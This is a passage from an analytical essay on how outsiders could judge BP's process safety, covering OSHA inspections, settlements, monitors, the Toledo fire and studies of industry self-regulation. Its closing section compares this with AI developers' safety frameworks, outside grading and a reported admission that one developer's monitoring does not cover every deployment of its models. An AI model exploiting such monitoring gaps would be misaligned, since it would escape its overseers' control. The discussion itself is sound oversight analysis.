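Legal cases can also show where a company's public statements differ from what it admits to a regulator. The law firm Crowell & Moring's note *Ninth Circuit Sends Warning on 10(b)(5) Consequences of Corporate Environmental Communication* discusses an earlier investor suit over leaks from BP's pipelines at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska. When BP settled pollution and pipeline cases in 2007 and 2011, it made admissions about its pipeline safety practices that differed from its press statements and annual report. A federal appeals court let part of the investor suit continue.

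Evidence from litigation needs careful handling because each side selects the documents and experts that help it. A damaging email may be typical of the company or the worst one in a very large set. Cross-examination corrects some of this bias, but many cases end before a trial. A complaint is even weaker evidence because it contains only what one side hopes to prove.

The larger limitation is time, since important documents about Macondo took three years to emerge and the investors' class action took almost seven. It also took a disaster to start these cases. Before April 2010, a shareholder who suspected that OMS did not extend to hired rigs would have had no loss to sue over, and so no way to make BP produce the contract for the Deepwater Horizon.

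## What inspectors and independent monitors saw

Unlike shareholders, government inspectors could enter a refinery or board a rig while operations still seemed to be going well, and some of their findings at BP were public before the next accident. The usefulness of these findings depended on which sites the inspectors chose, what the law let them check and how long they stayed.

### Grangemouth

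Between 29 May and 10 June 2000, BP's Grangemouth complex had a power failure, a burst steam main and a fire in a refinery unit. British law required an investigation, but according to Brightmine's *Lessons from Grangemouth*, the regulators could not publish the results until the legal proceedings were over. BP pleaded guilty to two charges, and a court fined it more than £1 million in January 2002. The Health and Safety Executive published its *Major Incident Investigation Report* in August 2003, three years after the incidents and 19 months before the Texas City explosion.

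The British investigators advised companies to set performance indicators for major hazards and to report against them. They also asked operators to "give increased focus to major accident prevention", a passage the U.S. Chemical Safety Board later quoted. The advice addressed the problem that safety targets can leave out the worst hazards. A reader in 2003 would have had good reason to ask whether BP had this weakness at other sites, though nothing in the Scottish incidents pointed to Texas City.

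### How OSHA chose sites before 2005

OSHA had reason to distrust injury rates long before Texas City. After the Phillips explosion of 1989, it told the president that the petrochemical industry had fewer recorded accidents than the rest of manufacturing but could still suffer catastrophes. It promised to take that risk into account when setting priorities.

In 1992 OSHA made planned, comprehensive inspections its main tool for enforcing the process safety standard. Inspectors would confirm that a company had a programme, compare it with the standard, and then check whether staff followed it by interviewing people, sampling records and visiting the plant. OSHA expected each inspection to take weeks or months. An inspector at Texas City who asked for the data from a few start-ups could have found the compliance gap that the CSB found after the explosion.

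Federal OSHA carried out nine planned process safety inspections nationwide between 1995 and March 2005, none of them at an oil refinery, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. State agencies, which enforce workplace safety law in some states but not in Texas, did 48, including six at refineries. Texas City had one such planned inspection, in 1998, the year before BP took over. Its other inspections followed accidents, complaints or referrals, and these usually cover less. OSHA recorded ten deaths at the site over 20 years and collected $77,860 in penalties in that period, excluding one case still open in March 2005.

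In the 1990s OSHA began collecting injury figures from individual workplaces to decide where to send inspectors. This was sensible for most hazards, but it directed attention away from Texas City, where the injury rate was a third of the industry average. The agency also lacked specialists. An official in its Houston South office, which covered Texas City, told the CSB that the office had the country's only fully trained and experienced process safety team, with three or four inspectors.

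In 1992, 13 years before the explosion, OSHA cited Amoco for a blowdown drum at Texas City similar to the one that later released the fatal cloud. OSHA had identified equipment that could release flammable liquid into the open air even if operators followed every procedure. It withdrew the citation in a settlement, and Amoco did not connect the drum to a flare.

Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB, said that with better enforcement, "rules already on the books would likely have prevented the tragedy in Texas City" (quoted in EHS Today's *CSB*, 2007). This is plausible for the start-up, where people ignored written limits and skipped a safety review, but less so for the trailers, because the industry's guidance on where to put them was too weak.

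The CSB compared OSHA with British regulators, who spent 80 to 150 days a year on planned inspections at each of the country's nine refineries. Their teams included specialists in process safety, instruments and human factors. More inspection would surely have helped at Texas City, but Britain's rules for major hazards, then only a year old, also applied to Grangemouth in 2000.

### The 2005 settlement and the Alaska leaks

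After the explosion, OSHA alleged more than 300 "egregious wilful" violations at Texas City. A wilful violation involves intentional disregard for the law or plain indifference to workers' safety. If OSHA also considers the conduct egregious, it can fine a company for each instance, so 50 faulty valves can count as 50 violations.

BP settled in September 2005. Besides paying the $21 million fine, it had to hire an independent auditor to evaluate the refinery's whole process safety programme, carry out every feasible recommendation, and check that individual equipment had adequate pressure relief. OSHA's *BP History Fact Sheet* gives the deadline for this work as 22 September 2009. Four more workers died at Texas City in the meantime. One was crushed by a lift, one was electrocuted and one was hit by a loader. The fourth died in January 2008 when the top of a pressure vessel blew off, which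 was the clearest process safety failure of the four.

In March 2006 a corroded BP pipeline at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska, spilled more than 200,000 gallons of oil. BP had checked for corrosion at selected points along the outside of the line but had not sent an inspection device through it since 1998. After a smaller leak that August, BP shut down part of the field. Federal pipeline safety rules did not then cover many low-pressure lines, including this one, so federal inspectors had no routine reason to look for corrosion there.

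BP's corrosion checks were therefore not effective enough. The leaks came from BP's oil production business and were public four years before Macondo, so outsiders already had evidence that the company's process safety problems extended beyond refining.

### The independent expert

The Baker Panel recommended that an outside monitor track BP's progress. In May 2007, BP announced that it had appointed L. Duane Wilson, a retired ConocoPhillips executive with experience in refining and process safety, for at least five years (BP, 2007). He was to report to the board each year through the chairman of its safety committee, which promised to publish a report based on his assessment.

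Wilson could reach the directors without going through the layers of management whose averaged figures had hidden earlier warnings. But BP did not announce that he could order repairs or shut down a unit, and the committee was responsible for the public report. He had also served on the Baker Panel, so he knew the refineries well but was judging progress on advice he had helped to write.

He monitored BP's five US refineries, so he could find compliance and effectiveness gaps at Texas City but not the coverage gap on a drilling rig. His appointment also didn't ensure that BP met the terms of its settlement with OSHA, which BP had not asked him to monitor.

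### OSHA's return to Texas City

OSHA inspected Texas City again from May to October 2009 to see whether BP had met its obligations under the settlement. It published the results on 30 October, almost six months before the Macondo blowout. The U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labors OSHA issues record-breaking fines to BP* reports proposed penalties of $87.4 million.

Of this sum, $56.7 million was for 270 "failure-to-abate" notices, which OSHA issues when a company has not corrected a violation it already knows about. Each notice cost $7,000 a day for 30 days, or $210,000. OSHA then found that 29 of the notices were duplicates and reduced the $56.7 million to $50.6 million. That leaves 241 notices, although OSHA continued to refer to 270.

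The notices concerned two provisions of the settlement. In some cases BP had not completed the pressure relief studies it had promised. These compliance gaps were unusually clear because BP had a legally binding list of tasks, an independent auditor's advice and four years to do the work.

The remaining $30.7 million was for 439 new alleged wilful violations. PropertyCasualty360's *More Pain at the Pump* (2009) breaks these down into 411 deficiencies in individual relief devices and 28 procedures that lacked operating limits. The 28 procedures may be the more significant finding, because BP's operating limits had included no maximum level for the tower that overflowed in 2005.

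BP contested the penalties. Claims Journal (2009) reported that the refinery's manager, Keith Casey, called its efforts "among the most strenuous and comprehensive" the industry had ever seen. OSHA accepted that BP had made many safety improvements since the explosion.

In March 2010, about six weeks before the blowout, OSHA published the results of another inspection, at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio. It alleged 42 wilful and 20 serious violations and proposed $3 million in penalties. Inspectors found that BP had complied with a 2007 settlement covering the site, according to Claims Journal (2010). But OSHA officials said BP had corrected the problems in one part of the refinery and left similar ones uncorrected in another.

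None of these findings concerned blowouts, and a faulty relief valve in Texas is very weak evidence about a well in the Gulf. The Toledo finding is more relevant, because if BP tended to fix only what an inspector had pointed out, outsiders had reason to worry about the parts of its business that no settlement covered, including drilling.

### How the citations ended

BP agreed in August 2010 to pay the full $50.6 million for the failure-to-abate notices and to set aside at least $500 million for safety work at Texas City. Independent experts would monitor the work, and BP would send OSHA quarterly reports. The U.S. Department of Labor's *BP to pay $50.6 million to resolve US Labor Department litigation* (2010) also mentions a liaison through which OSHA could raise problems with BP's boards in North America and London. In July 2012 OSHA confirmed that BP had corrected the violations behind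 the notices.

The 439 wilful citations fared less well. BP agreed in July 2012 to pay $13 million to settle 409 of them, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations*:

- BP accepted 57 as wilful and 31 as serious.
- OSHA combined 61 into 34 "repeat" citations.
- It combined another 150 into 92 citations with no classification.
- It withdrew 110 after BP supplied documents showing that the equipment was out of service, outside the standard, or in line with good engineering practice.

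BP continued to fight the last 30, which were about pressure loss in the pipes leading to relief valves. A relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. If friction in the inlet pipe lowers the pressure at the valve too much, the valve may open and close rapidly until it fails. OSHA said the loss should never exceed 3 percent of the pressure at which the valve opens.

The same issue decided most of the Toledo case. A judge threw out all but five of 65 items after a 19-day hearing, and in *Secretary of Labor v. BP Products North America, Inc* (2018), the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission upheld two of the 56 it reviewed. OSHA had asked for $2.87 million in penalties on the original 65 items, and the final penalty was $7,000. The industry standard recommended a limit of 3 percent but allowed more if an engineering analysis supported it, so the Commission ruled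 that OSHA had failed to prove that 3 percent was the only acceptable limit.

This ruling addressed OSHA's argument and did not establish that the valves were safe. BP's policy had allowed pressure losses of up to 7 percent until the company lowered the limit to 5 percent, six weeks after the inspection began. BP had commissioned a $6 million review of the refinery's 1,800 relief valves, and all of OSHA's pressure-loss figures came from it. Inspectors would have had much less to cite at a company that had never measured its valves.

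### BP's share of the gravest violations

On 16 May 2010, while oil was still flowing from the Macondo well, the Center for Public Integrity reported that two BP refineries accounted for 97 percent of the flagrant violations OSHA had found in the refining industry over the previous three years. The Center had obtained OSHA's data through a freedom of information request, and the data covered both a national programme of refinery inspections that began in June 2007 and the separate inspection of Texas City. Soon afterwards in Congress, Senator Al Franken asked BP's vice president for safety to explain the figure.

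| Company | Citations, June 2007 to February 2010 | Of which wilful, including egregious |
|---|---|---|
| BP | 862 | 829 |
| Sunoco | 127 | 8 |
| ConocoPhillips | 119 | 4 |
| Citgo | 101 | 2 |
| All refiners | not given | 851 |

FlowingData's *Egregious citations issued to BP* (2010) pointed out that BP had only about 8.5 percent of US refining. But BP's citation count exaggerates the difference between BP and its competitors, mainly because OSHA classed 760 of BP's citations as egregious and so counted them one by one. Without them, BP had 102 citations, about as many as Citgo.

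The total is also hard to reconcile with OSHA's announcements, in which the alleged wilful violations at Texas City and Toledo add up to 481. The Center probably also counted the 270 failure-to-abate notices, but adding those gives only 751.

Inspectors had also examined BP more closely than other companies. They spent six months at Texas City checking BP's compliance with a settlement that covered the whole refinery. Bill Hoyle, who had led the CSB's investigation of the explosion and later worked for the refinery workers' union, told the Center that inspectors in the national programme examined only one or two units at each site. Those inspectors still had 12 refineries to visit, and another 23 were exempt because they belonged to a voluntary safety programme.

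The counting method doesn't fully explain BP's share, because even without the egregious citations, BP received 69 of the industry's 91 wilful ones, about three-quarters. OSHA officials said they had treated BP more severely because it hadn't corrected problems that inspectors had already pointed out. The figures are therefore reasonable evidence that BP was slow to act on warnings, but much weaker evidence that its refineries had more faults than others. Even the first conclusion needs some caution, since OSHA later withdrew or reclassified most of the Texas City wilful citations.

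A low number of violations did not mean a refinery was safe either. Washington State's inspectors cited Tesoro's Anacortes refinery for 17 serious violations in October 2008, then dropped 14 of them after negotiations and cut the fine from $85,700 to $12,250. The refinery had a fatal fire 18 months after the citations.

The Center published its comparison too late to warn anyone about Macondo. The 2009 penalties were public before the blowout, but comparing them with other companies' records required a request for government data.

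### Inspections of the Deepwater Horizon

Offshore drilling had a different regulator, the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service. Its inspectors visited the Deepwater Horizon three times in 2010, last on 1 April, and reported no violations. They worked from a standard list of possible violations, including ones related to the condition of safety equipment and the records of blowout preventer tests.

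The rules that federal inspectors enforced did not cover much of what went wrong on Deepwater Horizon on 20 April 2010. No federal regulation required the pressure test that the crew misread, so inspectors had no official standard for how to run or interpret one. Offshore companies were also not required to have a safety management system. The government introduced that requirement in October 2010, after the blowout.

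The inspectors could therefore have found some compliance gaps, such as an overdue equipment test, but they had no mandate to ask whether BP had applied OMS to the rig. Their clean reports were probably accurate about what they checked, but would have falsely reassured anyone who took them as a judgment on the risk of a blowout.

### Monitors after 2010 and the fire at Toledo

The first monitor with a clear mandate over BP's drilling came almost three years after the blowout. When BP pleaded guilty to criminal charges over the spill, it agreed to a monitor for process safety and risk management in its deepwater drilling in the Gulf for four years, and to a separate ethics monitor. These arrangements could have exposed a coverage gap like the one at Macondo if they had been in place before the accident.

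BP kept some outside scrutiny of its refining for longer than the Baker Panel's five years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2016) shows that BP's board committee was still using an independent refinery safety expert. BP's board had also added several directors with relevant backgrounds, which the CSB accepted in place of the refining specialist it had recommended in 2007.

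On 20 September 2022 a fire at the BP-Husky Toledo refinery, which BP operated, killed two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. Naphtha, a flammable liquid, had overflowed into a drum meant for fuel gas. Workers draining the drum released more than 23,000 pounds of naphtha, which formed a vapour cloud and caught fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called the fire the largest fatal incident at a BP-operated US refinery since Texas City and put the damage at about $597 million.

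The operators faced far more alarms than they could handle. More than 3,700 had sounded in the previous 12 hours, with as many as 281 in one ten-minute period, as AIHA (2024) reported from the CSB's findings. A person can respond to about ten in that time. After the fire, OSHA asked BP to ensure that its hazard assessments accurately reflected the protection that level indicators provided, according to the Sentinel-Tribune's *Federal investigators find operating, training deficiencies contributed to fatal BP Products refinery* (2023). BP had also trusted level instruments too much at Texas City.

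The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded in its final report, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), that the refinery had failed to learn from Texas City. Naphtha had also filled the same vessel in 2019. BP investigated that incident, but Chemistry World reported that it did not develop new safeguards to prevent a recurrence. This was a weakness in BP's system for learning from incidents. Neither the 2019 incident nor BP's response seems to have been widely known outside the company before the fire.

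Inspectors and BP's lawyers spent more than eight years on OSHA's case over the 2009 inspection, but the case would not have pointed to this hazard. The disputed items concerned pressure relief, cross-connections and the location of buildings, and the overflow that killed the two brothers developed elsewhere in the refinery.

The Toledo fire suggests that BP had not fully corrected its failure to learn from near misses, but one fatal fire in 17 years does not prove that oversight had lapsed. BP may well have become safer after 2005. The number of deaths is weak evidence of this, partly because BP had fewer American refineries by 2022, having sold Texas City in 2013.

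Official records would have given a more favourable impression. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* reports that 25 of the CSB's 26 recommendations from Texas City were closed by March 2025. In one of them, the CSB had asked BP to act promptly on incident reports and share the lessons between refineries. It closed that recommendation as acceptable in November 2015, four years before the naphtha incident at Toledo.

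Some of the changes were physical. The American Petroleum Institute's new standard bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas, and inspectors can easily check for them. Husky Energy's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, had required blast-resistant trailers for maintenance contractors for about five years when the refinery exploded in 2018.

The only recommendation still open was the CSB's 2007 request that OSHA make companies review the safety effects of mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts. Eighteen years later, the CSB still rated OSHA's response unacceptable.

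## Whether adopting a safety system or code predicts safer operation

BP's record cannot show whether written safety systems usually work, because investigators examined the company after its disasters. A fairer test would compare many firms, including some without a system and some that never had a serious accident. Researchers have run several such tests, mostly on American chemical plants, which have many of the same hazards as refineries.

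A neighbour or investor wants to know whether plants with a safety system are safer than plants without one. A manager considering a system wants to know whether it would make her own plant safer. The answers can differ, just as people in hospital are sicker than people outside even when the treatment works. If the most dangerous plants are the most likely to adopt a system, plants with one may still be less safe than plants without one, even though the system makes them safer than they were.

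### Responsible Care and pollution

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's trade association, created a code called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to accept ten principles and more than 100 management practices, some of them on process safety, but members set their own targets. The code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association had never expelled a member for falling short by the time King and Lenox tested whether the code had reduced pollution, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

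The researchers used data on toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same industry, so that a large pesticide plant would not look worse than a small soap factory simply because of its size or products.

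Firms that joined the code were dirtier than comparable firms that stayed out. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than two among members. King and Lenox also found that members improved more slowly than similar firms, though this difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between firms, a test that relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Their results are good evidence that the code brought no large benefit, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

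The comparison can also make the code look worse than it is, because a firm that finds pollution hard to cut may join to learn from others and then make slow progress. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this problem in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. If Dow Chemical joined because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, for instance, its Louisiana plant would also come under the code, although nothing there had changed.

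An early version of their study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee compared with similar plants outside the code, and in several of the analyses their toxic air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 percent higher. The version published in 2013 estimated that members' total toxic pollution was 15.9 percent higher. The difference between these estimates shows that the result is sensitive to the method, but neither version found a reduction.

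The method also assumes that what a company learns at one plant does not make it cheaper to cut pollution at another. Statistical checks offered some protection in case this assumption is wrong, but spreading lessons between sites is one of the main purposes of a company-wide system.

An industry spokesman responded to critics by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had a security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). These changes may have strengthened Responsible Care, but they came too late to affect the results for the 1990s.

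### Responsible Care and accidents

After the Macondo blowout, the National Commission recommended that offshore drillers regulate themselves on the model of Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, pointed out that nobody had shown that this code or any like it prevented accidents. They matched federal accident records to 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

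Responsible Care members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. On its own, membership therefore predicted an accident rate about 40 percent higher. But members tended to be larger firms in more polluting lines of business, so the raw figures do not show that the code caused accidents.

To isolate the code's effect, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the fact that federal rules already forced some firms to cut certain air pollutants. The code also asked for pollution cuts, so joining cost these firms little extra. They therefore joined more often, for a reason presumably unrelated to accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the code and 1.32 with it, a reduction of 69 percent.

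This is the most encouraging result for self-regulation, but there are several reasons to doubt its size. It was significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than researchers usually accept. The estimated rate without the code is almost four times the actual rate at non-members' plants. The study also estimates that, without the code, members' plants would have had 6.70 accidents per 100 plants a year that involved process safety or breaches of rules related to the code. This is higher than the estimate for all accidents, which include these, so at least one of the two estimates must be badly off.

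A simpler method, which compared members' plants with similar plants outside the code, gave an estimate of 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of roughly 30 percent. That estimate seems more believable, though matching cannot account for unrecorded differences between plants. The main method showed no clear effect on fatal accidents.

### Certified systems and injuries

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined OHSAS 18001, a standard for workplace safety management systems. A company needs certain processes and procedures to meet the standard, but no particular injury rate. Unlike Responsible Care in the 1990s, OHSAS 18001 involves certification by an outside body. The study combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with government injury data for American workplaces.

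Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. To estimate the effect of certification itself, the researchers paired certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared the changes over time. If injuries fell from ten to seven at a certified factory and from ten to nine at the uncertified one, they would attribute two of the three fewer injuries to certification. They estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20 percent, and cases involving a job change or restricted duties by 24 percent.

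An OHSAS 18001 certificate was therefore a good sign, since safer workplaces obtained it and then became safer still. Some of the 20 percent may have another cause. A new manager might seek a certificate and replace dangerous machines in the same year, and the figure would then include the effect of replacing the machines. Employers also supply the injury figures, so a certified firm that discouraged reporting would look safer than it was.

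### Why the results differ

| Study | Outside certification | Who joined | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | No | Dirtier firms | Toxic emissions | None, or slower improvement |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | No | Firms that found pollution harder to cut | Toxic emissions | None, or an increase |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | No | Firms whose plants had more accidents | Serious accidents | About 30 to 69 percent fewer |
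| Viswanathan and colleagues | Yes | Workplaces with fewer injuries | Injuries and illnesses | 20 percent fewer |

The wider research on voluntary environmental programmes is just as divided. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list studies that found such programmes quite effective, others that found them useless, and a few that found them counterproductive.

Outside certification probably explains part of the difference in who joins. A careless firm could join Responsible Care, grade itself, and point to its membership if something went wrong. It would have more trouble persuading an independent certifier, so it might not apply to a programme that required one. Andrew King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that they rely on pressure from campaigners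 or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

The American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body inspected power stations and twice gave its own assessment to the government regulator, which ordered one shutdown. King and Lenox cite this as a case in which self-regulation may have worked because a government regulator backed it.

Certification cannot explain everything, because Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents in the same years that it failed to reduce pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to costs and benefits. A firm that avoids accidents saves on liability and insurance, and it can often avoid them by making its managers more attentive. Under the code, chief executives signed annual safety reports and faced questions from peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and a firm may gain nothing from cutting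 pollutants that the law does not limit.

Process safety includes both cheap and expensive measures. At Texas City, a code like Responsible Care would have been more likely to get the trailers moved, which would have cost little, than to get the flare built.

### What auditors look for

A certificate is only as reliable as the audit behind it, and safety researchers have long complained about audits. In *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011), Blewett and O'Keeffe concluded that auditing had become "a ritual". They described companies that produce paperwork for the audit and managers who pursue a high score instead of a safer workplace. They also found that some auditors lacked independence or skill, and that workers took little part in some audits.

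More recent research by Ben Hutchinson, with Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae, is consistent with this. According to a summary by Peter Bateman of the safety magazine *Safeguard*, Hutchinson found that audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that precede a disaster and served more to reassure. The Baker Panel had similarly criticised BP for using audits more to confirm that its systems existed than to find out whether they worked.

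These criticisms are compatible with a 20 percent fall in injuries. An auditor walking through a factory will probably notice a missing machine guard or a blocked exit, and fixing these prevents ordinary injuries. The auditor is much less likely to discover that a level gauge is miscalibrated or that no one has decided who may overrule a pressure test.

### Decoupling

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for an organisation's separation of its formal policy from its daily work. John Meyer and Brian Rowan introduced the idea in 1977, arguing that organisations adopt many rules and procedures because outsiders expect them to, whether or not these help with the work. Following them closely might interfere with the work, so the organisation keeps them for show and works as before. King and Lenox applied this idea to Responsible Care, suggesting that a firm might adopt the programme's outward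 form without changing its behaviour, either to deceive people or because its managers naively believed that joining was enough.

In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, which corresponds to the compliance gap, people do not follow the policy. For example, a Texas City supervisor signed for alarm tests that he had stopped. In means–ends decoupling, which corresponds to the effectiveness gap, people follow the policy but it does little for its stated purpose. The oil companies' "fantasy documents" on spills come close to this, and a chemical firm that met its waste-reduction duty by saving office paper would be another example. The coverage gap at Macondo fits neither form well, since BP had not yet applied much of its policy to the rig.

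The match is also imperfect because some gaps between paper and practice do not benefit the organisation. Decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense reassures outsiders while the work goes on undisturbed. Decoupling may describe the managers who certified an outdated start-up procedure every year, but it does not describe the corroded float in the blowdown drum's alarm. The float helped nobody, and a technician would presumably have replaced it if he had known about the corrosion. Some gaps come from neglect or ignorance, and a company may be glad to hear about those.

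### How much a published system should change an outsider's view

Decoupling paperwork from practice is easy, so careless firms can adopt the same documents as careful ones. King and Lenox call the result a "smoke screen", because a common code makes firms look alike from outside. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how little outsiders can learn from such a document.

Suppose 95 of 100 sound firms and 90 of 100 unsound ones publish a safety system. Of the 185 firms that publish one, 95 are sound, or about 51 percent. Reading that a firm has a system should therefore raise a reader's confidence that the firm is sound by about one percentage point, from 50 percent to 51.

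Now suppose inspections are repeatedly overdue at 20 of the sound firms and 70 of the unsound ones. Only 20 of these 90 firms are sound, so the reader's confidence that such a firm is sound should fall to 22 percent.

| What the reader learns (invented numbers) | Sound firms, of 100 | Unsound firms, of 100 | Chance that the firm is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| It publishes a safety system | 95 | 90 | 51 percent |
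| It publishes none | 5 | 10 | 33 percent |
| Its inspections are repeatedly overdue | 20 | 70 | 22 percent |
| Its inspections are not repeatedly overdue | 80 | 30 | 73 percent |

The ratio between the two middle columns determines how informative a published system is. Readers can learn almost nothing about a firm from the fact that it has one, because nearly every firm does. This would be true even if the systems worked very well wherever people followed them. The lack of a system is more informative, since it is twice as common among unsound firms as among sound ones. Requiring firms to publish can therefore be worthwhile, if only to identify the few that refuse.

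The real numbers are unknown. Overdue inspections may be a weaker sign than the example assumes, since BP's Carson refinery had hundreds of them without a disaster like Texas City. If inspections were overdue at 60 of the sound firms instead of 20, learning about them would lower the reader's confidence that a firm was sound only to 46 percent. The reader's initial confidence also matters. With the original numbers, a reader who was 90 percent sure that a firm was sound would still be 72 percent sure after learning that its inspections were overdue.

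### Injuries, emissions and rare disasters

Most of these studies measure injuries or routine emissions, which are poor guides to the risk of an explosion. King and Lenox chose emissions partly because accidents are so rare that they provide little information about a firm. Viswanathan and colleagues found a 20 percent fall in injuries, the kind of figure that reassured BP's executives about Texas City.

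The accident study comes closest to process safety, but an accident that puts three people in hospital is still far smaller than Texas City or Macondo. Catastrophes on that scale are so rare that even a larger sample of the same kind would not easily show whether a code prevents them. The 2,963 plants provided a combined 23,780 years of operation. If each plant had a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe per year, an illustrative figure, researchers would expect two or three in the whole sample. A code that halved the risk would prevent about one, which researchers could not distinguish from chance.

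## What is known about whether AI developers follow their published safety frameworks

Frontier AI safety frameworks, like BP's process safety policies, are commitments about rare and severe accidents. A developer promises to test its models for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and to add safeguards once a model reaches a set level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found such capability thresholds in nine companies' policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy and also publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, whose goals include preventing "dangerous use of our models via product surfaces and within Anthropic itself".

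OpenAI's clause sets a rule that the company could break, while Anthropic's sets a goal that the company could miss without breaking a commitment. Anthropic's clause does, however, explicitly cover the company's own use of its models.

### Strength, adherence and control

Whether a framework's text is strong, whether the developer follows it, and whether following it controls the risk are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model's hacking ability before release and to hold back any model that scores too high. The text is weak if it doesn't say what score is too high. The developer fails to follow it if staff release a model before finishing the test, or never test the models that only employees use. If a model passes a properly run test but later breaks into a company's computers, the developer has kept its promise without controlling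 the risk.

Failures to follow a framework correspond to BP's coverage and compliance gaps, and failures to control the risk correspond to its effectiveness gaps.

Vague commitments also make adherence harder to judge. It is difficult to show, for example, that a company broke a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. Similarly, BP's investors could sue over specific claims about safety but not over slogans. A simple count of broken promises would therefore favour the companies that promised least.

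### What outside graders have scored

The latest broad scoring of AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in July. The Institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, using 37 indicators, and the Institute averaged the grades. Two of the domains relate most directly to safety frameworks.

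| Company | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The frameworks column mainly assesses the text of companies' published frameworks. It uses indicators from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates these frameworks, and covers how a company identifies risks, sets thresholds, plans safeguards and assigns responsibility. The reviewers judged Anthropic's text the most detailed but complained that companies rarely set numerical thresholds. They also found that OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisory group, and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no procedure linking its thresholds to decisions about releasing models. xAI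 could therefore release a model that crossed one of its thresholds without clearly breaking its framework.

Even this column measures more than the text of published frameworks. The last four companies in the table had no published framework, but two of them, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, received some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

The risk assessment column comes closer to measuring conduct, because it covers the tests companies ran rather than the ones they promised. However, most of the evidence comes from the companies, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company that falsely reported running a promised test would get the same grade as one that ran it.

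According to the Index, OpenAI disclosed that external testing finished only after broad use inside the company. The reviewers found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. They credited Anthropic for committing to third-party audits in its framework, but noted that it had "no independent audit" of its risk assessment. These two findings about Anthropic may be compatible, since checking that staff followed procedures is different from checking that the test results were right.

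The overall grades are less useful for judging adherence. A company that followed its framework perfectly could still lose marks, for example, for not answering the Institute's own survey or for not endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) addresses conduct more directly, but it concerns a different set of promises, the eight commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI companies in 2023. These included making sure that products were safe before release and protecting models from theft. The first version, which seven companies signed, applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's existing best, so a company slightly behind its competitors could release a dangerous model that the commitments did not cover. A company might therefore have kept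 all eight commitments while many of its models fell outside them.

Companies also assess their own compliance. Anthropic's page about its voluntary commitments lists the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and METR among the organisations that have tested its models. Naming the testers makes the claim easier to check than a general assurance, but the list does not show what they saw or whether Anthropic acted on their advice.

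### What the developers have disclosed

Some of the most detailed evidence about practice comes from the developers themselves, and it includes admissions that BP seldom made in public. Anthropic acknowledged in a registration statement, filed with the SEC on 26 October 2026 ahead of a proposed share sale, that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment of its models, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. This is franker than BP's description of OMS in its 2009 annual report, although a company selling shares also has a legal motive to list everything that might go wrong. The admission does not identify which deployments had no monitoring.

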